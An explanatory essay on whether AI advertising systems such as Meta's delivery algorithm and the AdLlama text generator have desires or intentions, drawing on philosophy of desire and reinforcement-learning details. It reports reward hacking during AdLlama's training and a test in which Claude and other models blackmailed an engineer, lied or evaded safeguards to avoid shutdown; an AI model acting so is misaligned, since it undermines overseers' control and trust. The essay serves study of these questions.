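# Does an AI marketing system have desires or intentions, and who answers for what it does?

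## How does an AI marketing system decide what to show?

An AI marketing system is software that writes advertisements, chooses who sees them, and changes what it shows according to how people respond. The biggest ones belong to platforms such as Meta and Google, which sell advertising space on their own services and build the software that fills it. The research firm eMarketer forecasts digital advertising revenue of about $243 billion for Meta and about $240 billion for Google in 2026, according to Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry*.

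When a person writes a misleading advertisement, we can usually find someone who wanted the sale, meant the words and can answer for them. It is much less obvious that anyone meant the message when software writes, tests and distributes it without anyone reading it first. The system itself may have wanted clicks and intended to get them, the advertiser may have had the only desires involved and the software carried them out, or nobody may have intended that particular message. The answer depends largely on how the system works.

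"Decide" is engineers' shorthand here. The software computes a number for each available option and shows the option with the highest number, except when it tries out untested options to see how they do. People in the trade also say that such systems learn, prefer and pick winners. These words are convenient, but using them doesn't settle whether anything in the process counts as wanting or intending.

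### From a business goal to a screen

The process starts with the deployer, the person or firm that uses the system for its own ends, which here is usually the advertiser. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the advertiser gives Meta's automated campaigns an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets such as pictures and text. The objective is the score that the software works to raise, and the advertiser picks it from a menu of sales, app installs or leads (contacts with possible customers). Software can count clicks and, less reliably, purchases, but the menu has no option for a broader goal such as a thriving business, so the advertiser has to choose a measurable substitute at this first step.

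An advertiser who wants sales may have to give the system a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for them. In *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads*, Sobrado (2026) describes advertising his app, which turns running routes into posters. He had almost no sales at first, and according to Meta's guidance, a group of ads needs about 50 recorded events a week before the software has enough to learn from. He therefore counted smaller steps (landing on the website, creating an account, exporting an image), gave each one a money value, and shifted the values over time towards actual purchases. For a while, his campaign ran almost entirely on these proxies. He spent about $1,700 on ads in the first month, and sales had come to around $200 when he wrote.

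Next, the advertiser can write all the wording, or a language model (a program that composes text after training on a great deal of it) can produce variants. Then, each time someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose among tens of millions of advertisements. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*, from autumn 2026, describes two stages of selection. A retrieval system named Andromeda narrows the candidates to a shortlist that the person might like, and a heavier ranking model picks the winner. Rijo puts the shortlist in the thousands.

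The system then records whether the person clicks and feeds the result back into the models. Meta's models used to tie results to labels for a particular advertiser, campaign or advertisement, so a new advertisement started with no history. Language models now describe each advertisement by attributes such as brand, colour and style, so results for one carry over to similar ones. Matt Steiner, the Meta vice president who runs this infrastructure, told AdExchanger that this shortens the trial period for new advertisements but does not remove it.

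An AI marketing system can therefore learn at two stages, possibly at different speeds. Delivery adjusts during a campaign, giving more views to the ads that are doing well. A text generator may learn only once, from past campaigns, before any advertiser uses it. Both can still promote the same wording, since the generator can learn to produce phrases that draw clicks, and delivery can then show the ads containing them more often.

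### AdLlama: training a model to write for clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, the best documented example of such a text generator. Its authors are all current or former Meta employees. AdLlama powers Text Generation, a feature of the software advertisers use to set up campaigns. The advertiser types an original text, such as the paper's bookshop example, "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model returns variations, and the advertiser can select some, edit them, ask for more or ignore them all. An ad can run with at most five versions of the text.

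Meta built the first version of the feature by training Llama 2 Chat, its own open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to imitate examples of rewritten advertisements. A larger language model produced the examples, and paid human writers added more for an improved second version. The writers followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". This training did not measure whether the rewritten advertisements did any better with the public.

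AdLlama's extra training used results instead of examples. The obvious measure was the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times it appeared. But that rate depends on the picture, the audience and the line of business as well as the words. Meta already had data that avoided most of this problem, because advertisers often tested several texts for one advertisement while keeping everything else the same. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of these human-written texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

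They credit the difference within a pair to the wording, which seems mostly right, but chance also affects the results. A text with a true click rate of 3% will average 60 clicks from 2,000 views, and the count will often be seven or eight higher or lower. The delivery system may also have shown the two texts to somewhat different people, even with identical targeting settings.

From the pairs Meta trained a reward model, a second model whose only output is a score for a piece of text. Write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score of advertisement text $y$ given the prompt $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the reward model's parameters. The training assumes a standard rule, the Bradley-Terry model, for turning two scores into a probability that one text beats the other:

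$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2))}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that texts that won their pairs tend to score higher than the texts they beat. On pairs outside its training data, the finished reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. A version that predicted the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. The next stage nevertheless relied on the reward model's scores.

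In that next stage Meta trained the text generator itself by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The training looked for the parameters that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\phi) = \text{average of } \big( r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \, D_\phi(x) - \alpha \, \text{length}(y) \big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

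- $J(\phi)$ is the overall score of the language model in training, and $\phi$ stands for that model's parameters.
- The average runs over prompts $x$ from a dataset of about 5.5 million human-written examples, and over the texts $y$ that the model produces in answer to them.
- $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, in effect a prediction of how well the text will do.
- $D_\phi(x)$ is the drift: how far the model in training has moved, on prompt $x$, from a reference model, which in ordinary practice is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to every text they might produce and is zero when those probabilities match.
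- $\text{length}(y)$ is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the text.
- $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are weights that fix how much the drift and the length cost.

The training raises the predicted score minus a penalty for writing differently from the reference model and a penalty for length. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the texts otherwise grew too long.

This formula has no term for whether the words are true or whether the advertiser would stand behind them. The drift penalty offers some indirect protection, because it penalizes invented offers if the reference model seldom produces them, but a high enough predicted score can outweigh the penalty.

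During training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the texts began to turn repetitive or irrelevant. Engineers call this reward hacking. The training exploits errors in the reward model and stops improving the text quality that the reward model was supposed to measure. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by using a second reward model, trained on other data, and a small round of human judgements to choose which saved version of the text-generating model to keep. The human judges used their own sense of what a decent advertisement is, which the formula did not include.

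### What the 2024 test found

The test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the rest got the better of the two imitation models. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and about 3.1% for the rest, a relative increase of 6.7%. The p-value was 0.0296, so a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. The standard error in the paper implies a wide 95% range for the increase, from under 1% to about 13%. Without adjustment for the advertisers' history and line of business, the gap is bigger, 3.44% against 3.04%.

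Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9, against 16.8) for about the same number of advertisements. This gave the delivery system more texts to choose from, which may explain part of the gain. The study compared AdLlama with another AI model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama would perform against good human copy.

The experiment, run in 2024 on a 7-billion-parameter model, is old by the standards of the field and narrower than the products now on sale. No AI-written variation reached the public until an advertiser had selected it. Jiang and colleagues say they used click-through rate as a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view, because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. The model learned in a single round from past data. They suggest that later versions could feed the results of AI-written advertisements back into training, which would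 let a model try kinds of text that do not appear in the historical data.

### What platforms automate in late 2026

Meta sells most of its automation under the name Advantage+. Rijo explains that plain "Advantage" features widen a choice a person has made, while "Advantage+" features replace it, a branding distinction most practitioners now ignore. A campaign has full Advantage+ status only if budget, audience and placement are all automatic, so an advertiser who rules out even one placement for the campaign loses that status. Under the automatic audience setting, the advertiser's targeting choices become suggestions, and location and minimum age remain the practical limits.

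The newest tools also help create the advertisement itself. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reports that Meta's business assistant, which advises advertisers in conversation, will be able to generate creative elements, update targeting and change an advertisement's budget. It will draw on a record of what the advertiser has tried and the goals they have described. Meta is also testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and tone guidelines. MGID, another advertising platform, says its tool monitors engagement and generates new variations as an advertisement's performance declines.

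Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he wants advertisers to enter a credit card number and a business goal and have AI do the rest. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that this could arrive as soon as the end of 2026, but media buyers interviewed in spring 2026 thought it was much further off. Meta does not appear to have met this aim. In June 2026 it presented an "end-to-end" set of creative tools. Advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. In the Greek trade press, advertising.gr's *Meta* reported that the creative platform would launch in the following months. The October announcements still concern an assistant that works with an advertiser. When Meta (2026) published its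 third-quarter results, the milestones Zuckerberg named were launches of AI models, and he did not claim that advertising was fully automatic.

Advertisers differ in how much they automate. Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, told Marketing Brew that she had yet to find a client willing to hand creative work to Meta's tools. Jeremy Schulkin of Hawke Media said that his agency put 60% to 70% of its Meta spending into Advantage+ campaigns, mostly for placement and budget, but complained that they directed money to poor placements. Marketers also described hunting for AI features that Meta had switched on without telling them. Meta replied that since March 2026 it has offered features that save an advertiser's refusal of automatic creative changes for future campaigns.

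Advertisers still decide what to sell and at what price, what goal to set, how much to spend, which material to supply, and whether to leave the automatic settings on. Steiner calls these decisions strategy, which he thinks machine learning models cannot set. They are all general, but no one now has to choose which sentence a particular reader sees at a particular moment.

### The bookshop case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are too. It puts the parts of the chain together in their simplest form.

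The owner of a bookshop sets up a campaign, sets clicks as the goal, and leaves automatic text on, so the system can write versions and run them without approval. The system runs two texts, an accurate one (text A) and one that falsely announces the "last day of the sale" (text B). It shows each text 10,000 times, compares the clicks, and gives the next 80,000 views to whichever got more.

| | Text A (honest) | Text B (false) |
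|---|---|---|
| Trial views | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks in the trial | 200 | 260 |
| Click-through rate | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Clicks from 80,000 further views | 1,600 expected, had A run | about 2,080 |

The system has done well by the measure the owner chose. If the two texts were equally attractive, a gap this wide would occur by chance in only about 1 in 200 such trials, so B very probably draws more clicks, and choosing it brings in about 480 extra. But choosing B also gives a false claim 90,000 of the campaign's 100,000 views. No person wrote B, and no one at the shop or the platform read it.

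The case leaves out any checks that a real platform might run on its advertisements, as well as the safeguard in the AdLlama test, where the owner would have seen B before it ran. But once the two texts exist, a simple rule that picks the larger of 2.0 and 2.6 is enough to spread the falsehood, and neither number shows whether a sale was ending.

### Some words, and three questions

A desire is a state that represents or tracks an outcome and disposes its holder to bring that outcome about, though theories differ on what else a desire requires. The bookshop owner's wish for customers is an example. An intention is the aim with which someone does something, or a settled plan to do it. People have many desires they don't intend to act on. The owner may want to spend a month by the sea but have no plan to go.

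In philosophy, intentionality is different from intention. It means that a state is about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the rain, whether or not the believer plans anything. Agency is the capacity to act for goals, as distinct from merely causing effects. A cat stalking a bird has agency on most accounts, but a falling roof slate has none, however much damage it does. Something can have agency in this sense without being morally responsible, as with the cat, which few people would blame.

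With these words in hand it is possible to ask three things about text B that ordinary talk tends to run together.

The advertisement had many uncontroversial causes, including the owner's settings, the engineers' choice of objective, the old advertisements in the training data, and the 260 clicks in the trial, without which B would have lost.

Causing something is not enough to make it one's act. The people who clicked on B helped cause the 80,000 further views, but it would be odd to accuse them of spreading a falsehood. To call the advertisement someone's act is to say that an agent was doing something in putting it out, and it is an open question whether the owner, the platform or the system was such an agent.

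Answering for an action can mean explaining it, apologising, taking the blame or paying, and the person who has to answer is not always the one who acted. If a dog bites a postman, the dog's owner may have to pay. A shopkeeper may have to answer for a false notice that an assistant put in the window overnight, even if the shopkeeper never saw it.

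## Does such a system have desires?

Whether the software that spread text B wanted clicks depends on what a desire is. Philosophers disagree about that, though they agree much more about what desires tend to do. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea would be a good idea. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) differ over which of these effects is essential to the desire and which merely tend to come with it. The choice of theory rarely changes the answer for people, who usually show all these effects together, but it matters for software, which shows some without the others.

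The desire could also belong to one part of the system or to the whole. The delivery algorithm keeps updating an estimate of each text's click rate. The text generator writes the texts, and the reward model scores them only while the generator is being trained. The bookshop case doesn't specify how its generator learned to write, so suppose it learned as AdLlama did, from a reward model trained on past clicks.

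### Being disposed to bring something about

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But a person can want a mango and stay at home because the shop is too far away, so later versions require only a disposition to act. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a philosophy blog post, gives the version from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984): to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The clause about beliefs allows for mistakes, since someone who wants tea may open the coffee tin if she thinks the tea is in there.

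This theory also explains how desires differ from beliefs. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he corrects the basket. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a difference in "direction of fit". Michael Smith, who defended the action-based theory in the 1980s and 1990s, said roughly that a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, whereas a desire tends to stay and move its holder to change things.

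The delivery algorithm has states of both kinds. Its estimate for text B falls if the clicks don't come, just as the detective's list would change. When clicks are scarce, its objective stays the same and the algorithm changes what it shows. The algorithm also fits Stalnaker's definition, because if its estimates are right, giving B the remaining 80,000 views brings in more clicks. So on this theory the algorithm desires clicks, if a running estimate can count as a belief.

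The reward model is harder to classify. During its own training, its scores changed to match past results, like a detective's record of what a shopper buys. Afterwards the scores stayed fixed and the generator changed to suit them, so they worked like the shopper's own list. But the reward model, like a list, brings nothing about by itself, so it has no desires on an action-based theory.

Critics think that the theory counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. We can exclude her case by requiring that a person who desires an outcome be disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about. But the philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and serve that way because the belief unnerves him. Graham Oddie describes Radioman, who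 has a chip in his brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. Radioman has the belief and the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, since he may find nothing appealing about a playing radio.

The bookshop optimiser looks a lot like Radioman. Defenders of the theory can answer the tennis case by saying that a desire must have the *function* of producing the action, and a belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. This requirement doesn't exclude the optimiser, because engineers gave it its objective to steer what the software shows.

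If we grant the optimiser a desire on these terms, it is a rather crude one. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) describes Millie, who wants to drink milk but isn't disposed to drink the only milk she has, which is spoiled. The paper concludes that a person can want something even though some ways of getting it would not satisfy the desire. The bookshop owner presumably wants clicks in the way Millie wants milk, and would not count clicks won by a false notice. The optimiser counts every click alike and is disposed to get clicks by any means, which the owner may never have wanted.

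### Desires as explanations

Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Taking that stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, working out what it would be rational for it to do, and expecting it to do that. Dennett argues that mindless parts can't by themselves rule out desires in the whole, since a human body is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, none of which has a mind.

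In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the Munich philosopher Christian List applies this approach to AI. He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of possible states. Given those definitions, he thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. We would miss much of what they can do if we described only their algorithms.

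List answers the objection that an AI system is just a mechanism by arguing that one thing can have correct descriptions at several levels. It can be true both that a voter is a biophysical system with neurons firing and that she voted for a party because she preferred its policies. For Dennett, being an intentional system just means being predictable by attributing beliefs and desires. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system really has the capacity they describe, much as physicists treat the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence for gravity.

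List admits that language models create a difficulty, because they can answer the same question differently when the wording changes. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that internal states that work as beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found that language models had learned representations of places and dates that held up across different prompts. All this supports his claim about beliefs much better than his claim about desires, because a model could represent the world accurately without being disposed to act in it.

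In the bookshop case, the intentional stance treats the optimiser as wanting clicks and believing that B gets more of them, and so correctly predicts that it will show B. But we can predict the same thing without attributing a desire to it, from the rule that it shows whichever text got more clicks in the trial.

The oldest objection to this approach is that it attributes desires too widely, even to a thermostat. A thermostat has a target temperature and a reading of the actual one, and it turns the heating on when the reading is too low. We could say that it desires 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. If such things have desires, then saying that an advertising system has them tells us hardly anything.

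List asks whether his account would give free will to simple optimising algorithms, such as a thermostat or a chess computer. He replies that we should view a system as choosing only where this is clearly the better explanation, and that the mechanical explanation of a thermostat works perfectly well and is arguably simpler. In a footnote he adds that if a supposedly mechanical description of the chess computer has to use the objective function to say which move comes next, it may not have eliminated choice. The same could be said of the bookshop rule, which has to mention clicks. But the rule mentions them only as two numbers to compare, and we can explain why it picks the larger one without referring to beliefs or desires.

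The answer can depend on how much better the explanation must be. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024), an earlier version of the paper, required that viewing the system as an agent be "explanatorily indispensable", while the later version requires only good explanatory reasons. The bookshop optimiser probably fails both tests, but a real delivery system might pass the weaker one. An advertiser who knows that the system is trying to get purchases can predict a good deal about how it will treat a new advertisement, a bigger budget or a different audience, and couldn't predict any of this from the billions of numbers inside the models.

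Complexity alone shouldn't be enough to attribute desires to a system. List suggests that if a system is so complex that other explanations become practically infeasible, we may treat it as we treat people. But a thunderstorm is too complex to calculate molecule by molecule, and attributing desires to it doesn't improve the forecast. We have more reason to attribute desires to a system if it reaches the same result by different routes when circumstances change. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while people can choose from a wide range of actions, and it treats adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. The bookshop optimiser, with two texts and one fixed rule, is close to the thermostat. A system that selects from tens of millions of advertisements and keeps revising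 its predictions is somewhat closer to a goal-directed agent.

The intentional stance works less well for the assembly than one might expect. If the owner changes the campaign's goal from clicks to sales, the delivery algorithm starts favouring texts that lead to purchases, but the generator goes on writing the kind of text that drew clicks in its training data. Someone who assumed the system wants sales and predicted its wording from that would often be wrong, because the two parts no longer serve the same goal.

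### Learning from results

The philosopher Fred Dretske excluded the thermostat for a different reason. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a behaviour is an action only if it comes from learning. For example, a bird might learn to eat red pellets. Some state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. The bird pecks while in that state, finds the pellets tasty, and learns to peck whenever the state occurs, partly *because* the state correlates with red pellets. The state has then become something like a thought about pellets, and what it is about helps to explain the pecking. The bird's desires determine which results drive the learning. A thermostat hasn't learned to turn on the heating when the temperature drops, because its makers wired that connection.

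Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions are still too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them because it learned to label pictures of pandas as pandas on the basis of internal patterns that went with such pictures. But labelling pictures for a programmer who supplies the right answers hardly looks like pursuing a goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the system must learn to produce its outputs because of their consequences, including the situations in which it will have to act next.

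Some reinforcement learning does this with a quantity called the temporal difference error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The system raises its estimate for the action it has just taken when $\delta$ is positive and lowers it when $\delta$ is negative.

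Suppose an advertising system can show a newcomer either a plain picture of the shop or a discount offer. Nobody clicks on the picture, so $R = 0$, but people who see it are more likely to click the next day, when the best action is worth 0.05 clicks. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the picture is 0.01, then $\delta = 0 + 0.045 - 0.01 = 0.035$, and the estimate rises until it settles at 0.045. The discount offer gets 0.02 clicks at once but leaves people bored, so the best next action is worth only 0.01 and the offer's estimate settles at 0.029. The system ends up choosing the picture because it leads to more clicks later.

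The bookshop optimiser can't do this. Its task is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. It has to find out which option works best, and showing text A to one reader doesn't alter what the next reader will do. Butlin says systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because they don't learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. So on his view the software that chose B had no goal, although a delivery system that learned to put advertisements in a useful order for the same person might well have one.

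It is harder to say whether the text generator is an agent. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He denies that plain language models are agents, since they learn to predict the next word in existing text, and their guesses don't affect what they see next. He mentions models refined by reinforcement learning but doesn't say whether they are agents. AdLlama's training may meet his condition. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the reward model scores the whole text, so training can favour an opening word because of the ending it makes possible. But each episode is very short, and no reader takes part in it. If this is enough, the generator remains an agent after training stops, because Butlin thinks agency depends on the history behind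 a system's outputs, not on whether it can still learn.

Timothy Schroeder goes further and identifies desire with reward-based learning. *Desire* (Schroeder 2006) describes three main views of what is essential to desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, and that it opens us to reward-based learning. The third is his own, from *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. His argument comes from neuroscience. He thinks that action, pleasure and some aspects of attention share a single cause in the brain, the reward system that releases dopamine, and that this system's output is a learning signal. If desire is the common cause of all its familiar effects, he argues, it must be this learning signal.

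The theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which many people find hard to accept. It also reverses two of Butlin's verdicts. If we drop the assumption that only organisms can qualify, the delivery algorithm has a fairly good claim to a desire for clicks, because its record of clicks drives its learning. The finished generator has no desires, because it no longer learns. This may count against applying the theory so literally, since a person who stopped learning would surely still want things.

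### Feeling, and seeing something as good

None of this is likely to satisfy someone who thinks that what Radioman lacks is any feeling for radios. On the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends this theory by arguing that a state can't be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also thinks we can imagine creatures that can't act but are pleased by some things and displeased by others, and it seems natural to say that they want what would please them.

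On this theory, no part of the advertising system has desires unless it can feel, and we have no good reason to think that a click counter can. What engineers call "reward" is a number used to adjust other numbers, though the word may suggest feeling. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that experiences which feel good or bad represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided, and treats consciousness as a separate question. A record of clicks could perhaps represent clicks as something to obtain, but it would take a further argument to show that anything felt good.

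The pleasure theory has problems even when applied to people. We usually think that getting what we want *causes* pleasure, which would be odd if the desire were just the disposition to be pleased. The neuroscience is disputed too. Carolyn Morillo identified pleasure with activity in the dopamine system, but rats without a working reward system can apparently still enjoy tastes.

Other philosophers think that desire also requires an evaluation. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe held that we can understand someone's wanting a thing only if we know what seems desirable to him about it. He has to see it "under the aspect of some good", though he may be wrong to think it has that good quality. Stampe and Oddie suggest that a desire is rather like a perception in which something *appears* good. This explains why people can believe that an operation would be good for them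 without wanting it at all. T. M. Scanlon, who writes of reasons instead of goodness, describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to whatever seems to count in favour of a thing.

The reward model only scores texts, and its scores are predictions of which text other people would click on. It can make these predictions without seeing any text as good, just as a bookmaker can give a horse short odds without caring whether it wins. The delivery algorithm's figure of 2.6% for text B is also just a prediction, and the rule that favours higher figures doesn't represent clicks as good in any respect. If good-based theories are right, then the bookshop software probably has no desires.

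However, these theories have trouble explaining animals' desires. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it probably has no concept of goodness. If the rat can have a desire without that concept, it's less clear why software should need it.

| | Disposition to act | Intentional stance | Butlin's learning condition | Schroeder's learning theory | Pleasure or apparent good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
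| Bookshop delivery algorithm | Yes, for clicks | Adds little to the simple rule | No | Yes, for clicks | No evidence |
| Text generator after training | Only if its habits serve an outcome | Some help in predicting style | Perhaps | No | No evidence |
| Reward model | No | No | No, it learned from labelled pairs | No, it drives another model's learning | It scores, but only to predict |
| Whole assembly | Yes, through delivery | Only while the parts share a goal | Only if delivery learns to look ahead | Yes, through delivery | No evidence |

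This pattern is untidy partly because engineers have divided the work among separate components. In an animal, the same brain evaluates things, acts and learns from the result. In the bookshop's system, a reward model did the evaluating before the campaign began, a generator that no longer learns does the writing, and the delivery algorithm learns but can't write. The best candidate for a desire in the system is the delivery algorithm's disposition to get clicks, and the case for it is strongest on the theories of desire that require the least.

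### Does a model want what its training rewarded?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. The generator may therefore not want high scores, even though training pushed it towards them. In the training methods Turner discusses, reward is a number that determines how the training procedure changes the model. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the output. The model ends up with the habits or aims that this process happened to strengthen, which may or may not include an aim of getting reward.

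Suppose the bookshop's generator wrote "last day of the sale" because training had strengthened phrases of that kind. The generator may contain a state that tracks whether readers will click, or one that tracks what the reward model would score highly. It may also track neither and just have a habit of putting urgent phrases into advertisements for shops. Text B would look the same in each case. AdLlama learned from the reward model's rough predictions, not from clicks on its own texts, so its training was only loosely connected to clicks.

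AdLlama's training procedure searched for high scores by altering the generator. The generator could have drifted into repetitive text without representing a score at all, so the reward hacking doesn't show that it wanted high scores.

Butlin can accept most of this. He says his account of goals doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A model's training history can give it a goal in his sense, a standard by which its outputs succeed or fail, even if nothing inside the model represents that goal. But on most of the theories above, a desire requires a state that represents or tracks an outcome, and a history of reward doesn't guarantee such a state.

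Turner's point is much weaker for the delivery algorithm. The algorithm uses click counts to make each choice, so we know which outcome it tracks.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Experiments can partly settle whether a language model tracks any outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made language models choose which of two described outcomes they preferred, over many pairs. They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that should usually be higher for the preferred outcome in a pair. AdLlama's reward model got its scores from pairs of advertisements in much the same way.

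Random answers would not fit such numbers well. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, with fewer of these circles. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models in a meaningful sense.

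Questionnaire answers like these are evidence of desire on List's definition, since a ranking of possible states is enough. They are weaker evidence on the action-based theory, because a model that prefers an outcome in a questionnaire has done nothing to bring it about and may do nothing when it gets the chance. A forced choice also produces an answer even if the model has no preference, and the model could give coherent answers by imitating the sort of person who would give them.

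The stability of these systems' preferences is also in doubt. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences leading language models expressed in surveys about cultural values changed a great deal with the way the questions were presented. The study didn't cover wants in general, but it weakens the case for inferring desires from questionnaire answers, because a person's desires, such as the wish to keep her job, don't usually depend on the format of the question.

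Some experiments let models act. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a fictional scenario where it could either accept replacement or blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Claude chose blackmail. Anthropic then tested 16 major models and reported that many of them lied, evaded safeguards or did other things to avoid being shut down. This is closer to what an action-based theory needs, because the models took steps towards an outcome rather than only saying they preferred it. But a scenario with only two options is still a kind of forced choice, and a model might follow the plot of a familiar story without wanting to survive. Simon Goldstein, the philosopher interviewed in the article, is unsure whether today's models have beliefs and desires. He says they lack some features of belief, such as coherence and the ability to change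 their opinions.

It would be risky to apply any of these results to an advertising generator. AdLlama is a small model, and Mazeika and colleagues found the greatest coherence in large ones. We can also infer very little about preferences for clicks from preferences about shutdown. A more direct test would be to tell the generator that urgent phrases put this shop's customers off, and see what it writes. If it dropped "last day of the sale" and found another way to attract them, that would be some evidence that it was tracking their response. If it kept using the phrase, habit would be the better explanation.

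## Can it act with an intention?

The bookshop owner may want the rival shop across the road to close and know that a sale will hurt it, but hold the sale only to clear the shelves. So even if the delivery algorithm wants clicks, as some theories of desire allow, it doesn't follow that it intended anything by showing text B, let alone to mislead anyone.

Anscombe distinguished three uses of the word "intention". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, illustrates them with its own writing. The author intends to finish the thesis by the end of the year, types with the intention of finishing it, and is working on it intentionally. In the bookshop case, we are mostly interested in the second use, the intention with which the system showed text B.

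### Reasons, causes and plans

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives the agent's reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social" because it starts from what people can ask one another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of someone moving an arm up and down. The answer to "Why?" is to pump water, and the answer to "Why pump water?" is to refill the house supply. Each answer redescribes the same action, and an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions. Oedipus's blow was intentional under the description "striking a man" but not under "striking his father". If asked why he was hitting his father, he would have said he didn't know he was.

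The optimiser's action can also be described in several ways. It gave the remaining views to the text with more clicks, it showed text B, and it told people falsely that a sale was ending. If we ask why it showed B, "because B got more clicks" is a fair answer, though an engineer has to give it. Anscombe might have accepted that, because she thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it can't express. But we can't give a similar answer if we ask why it told people that the sale was ending. The delivery software doesn't register what B means, and it would have promoted an unrelated text, such as a recipe, if that had drawn more clicks.

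*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out the conditions for acting with an intention given by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who explained actions by their causes. Someone who boards a plane with the intention of flying to London must have a favourable attitude to flying there, believe that boarding this plane is a way of doing it, and board because of that attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action "in the right way". Berkich's example is Smith, who boards a plane marked "London" to reach London, England. The plane is going to London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith boarded because of his attitude and belief, and he gets what he wanted, but only by accident.

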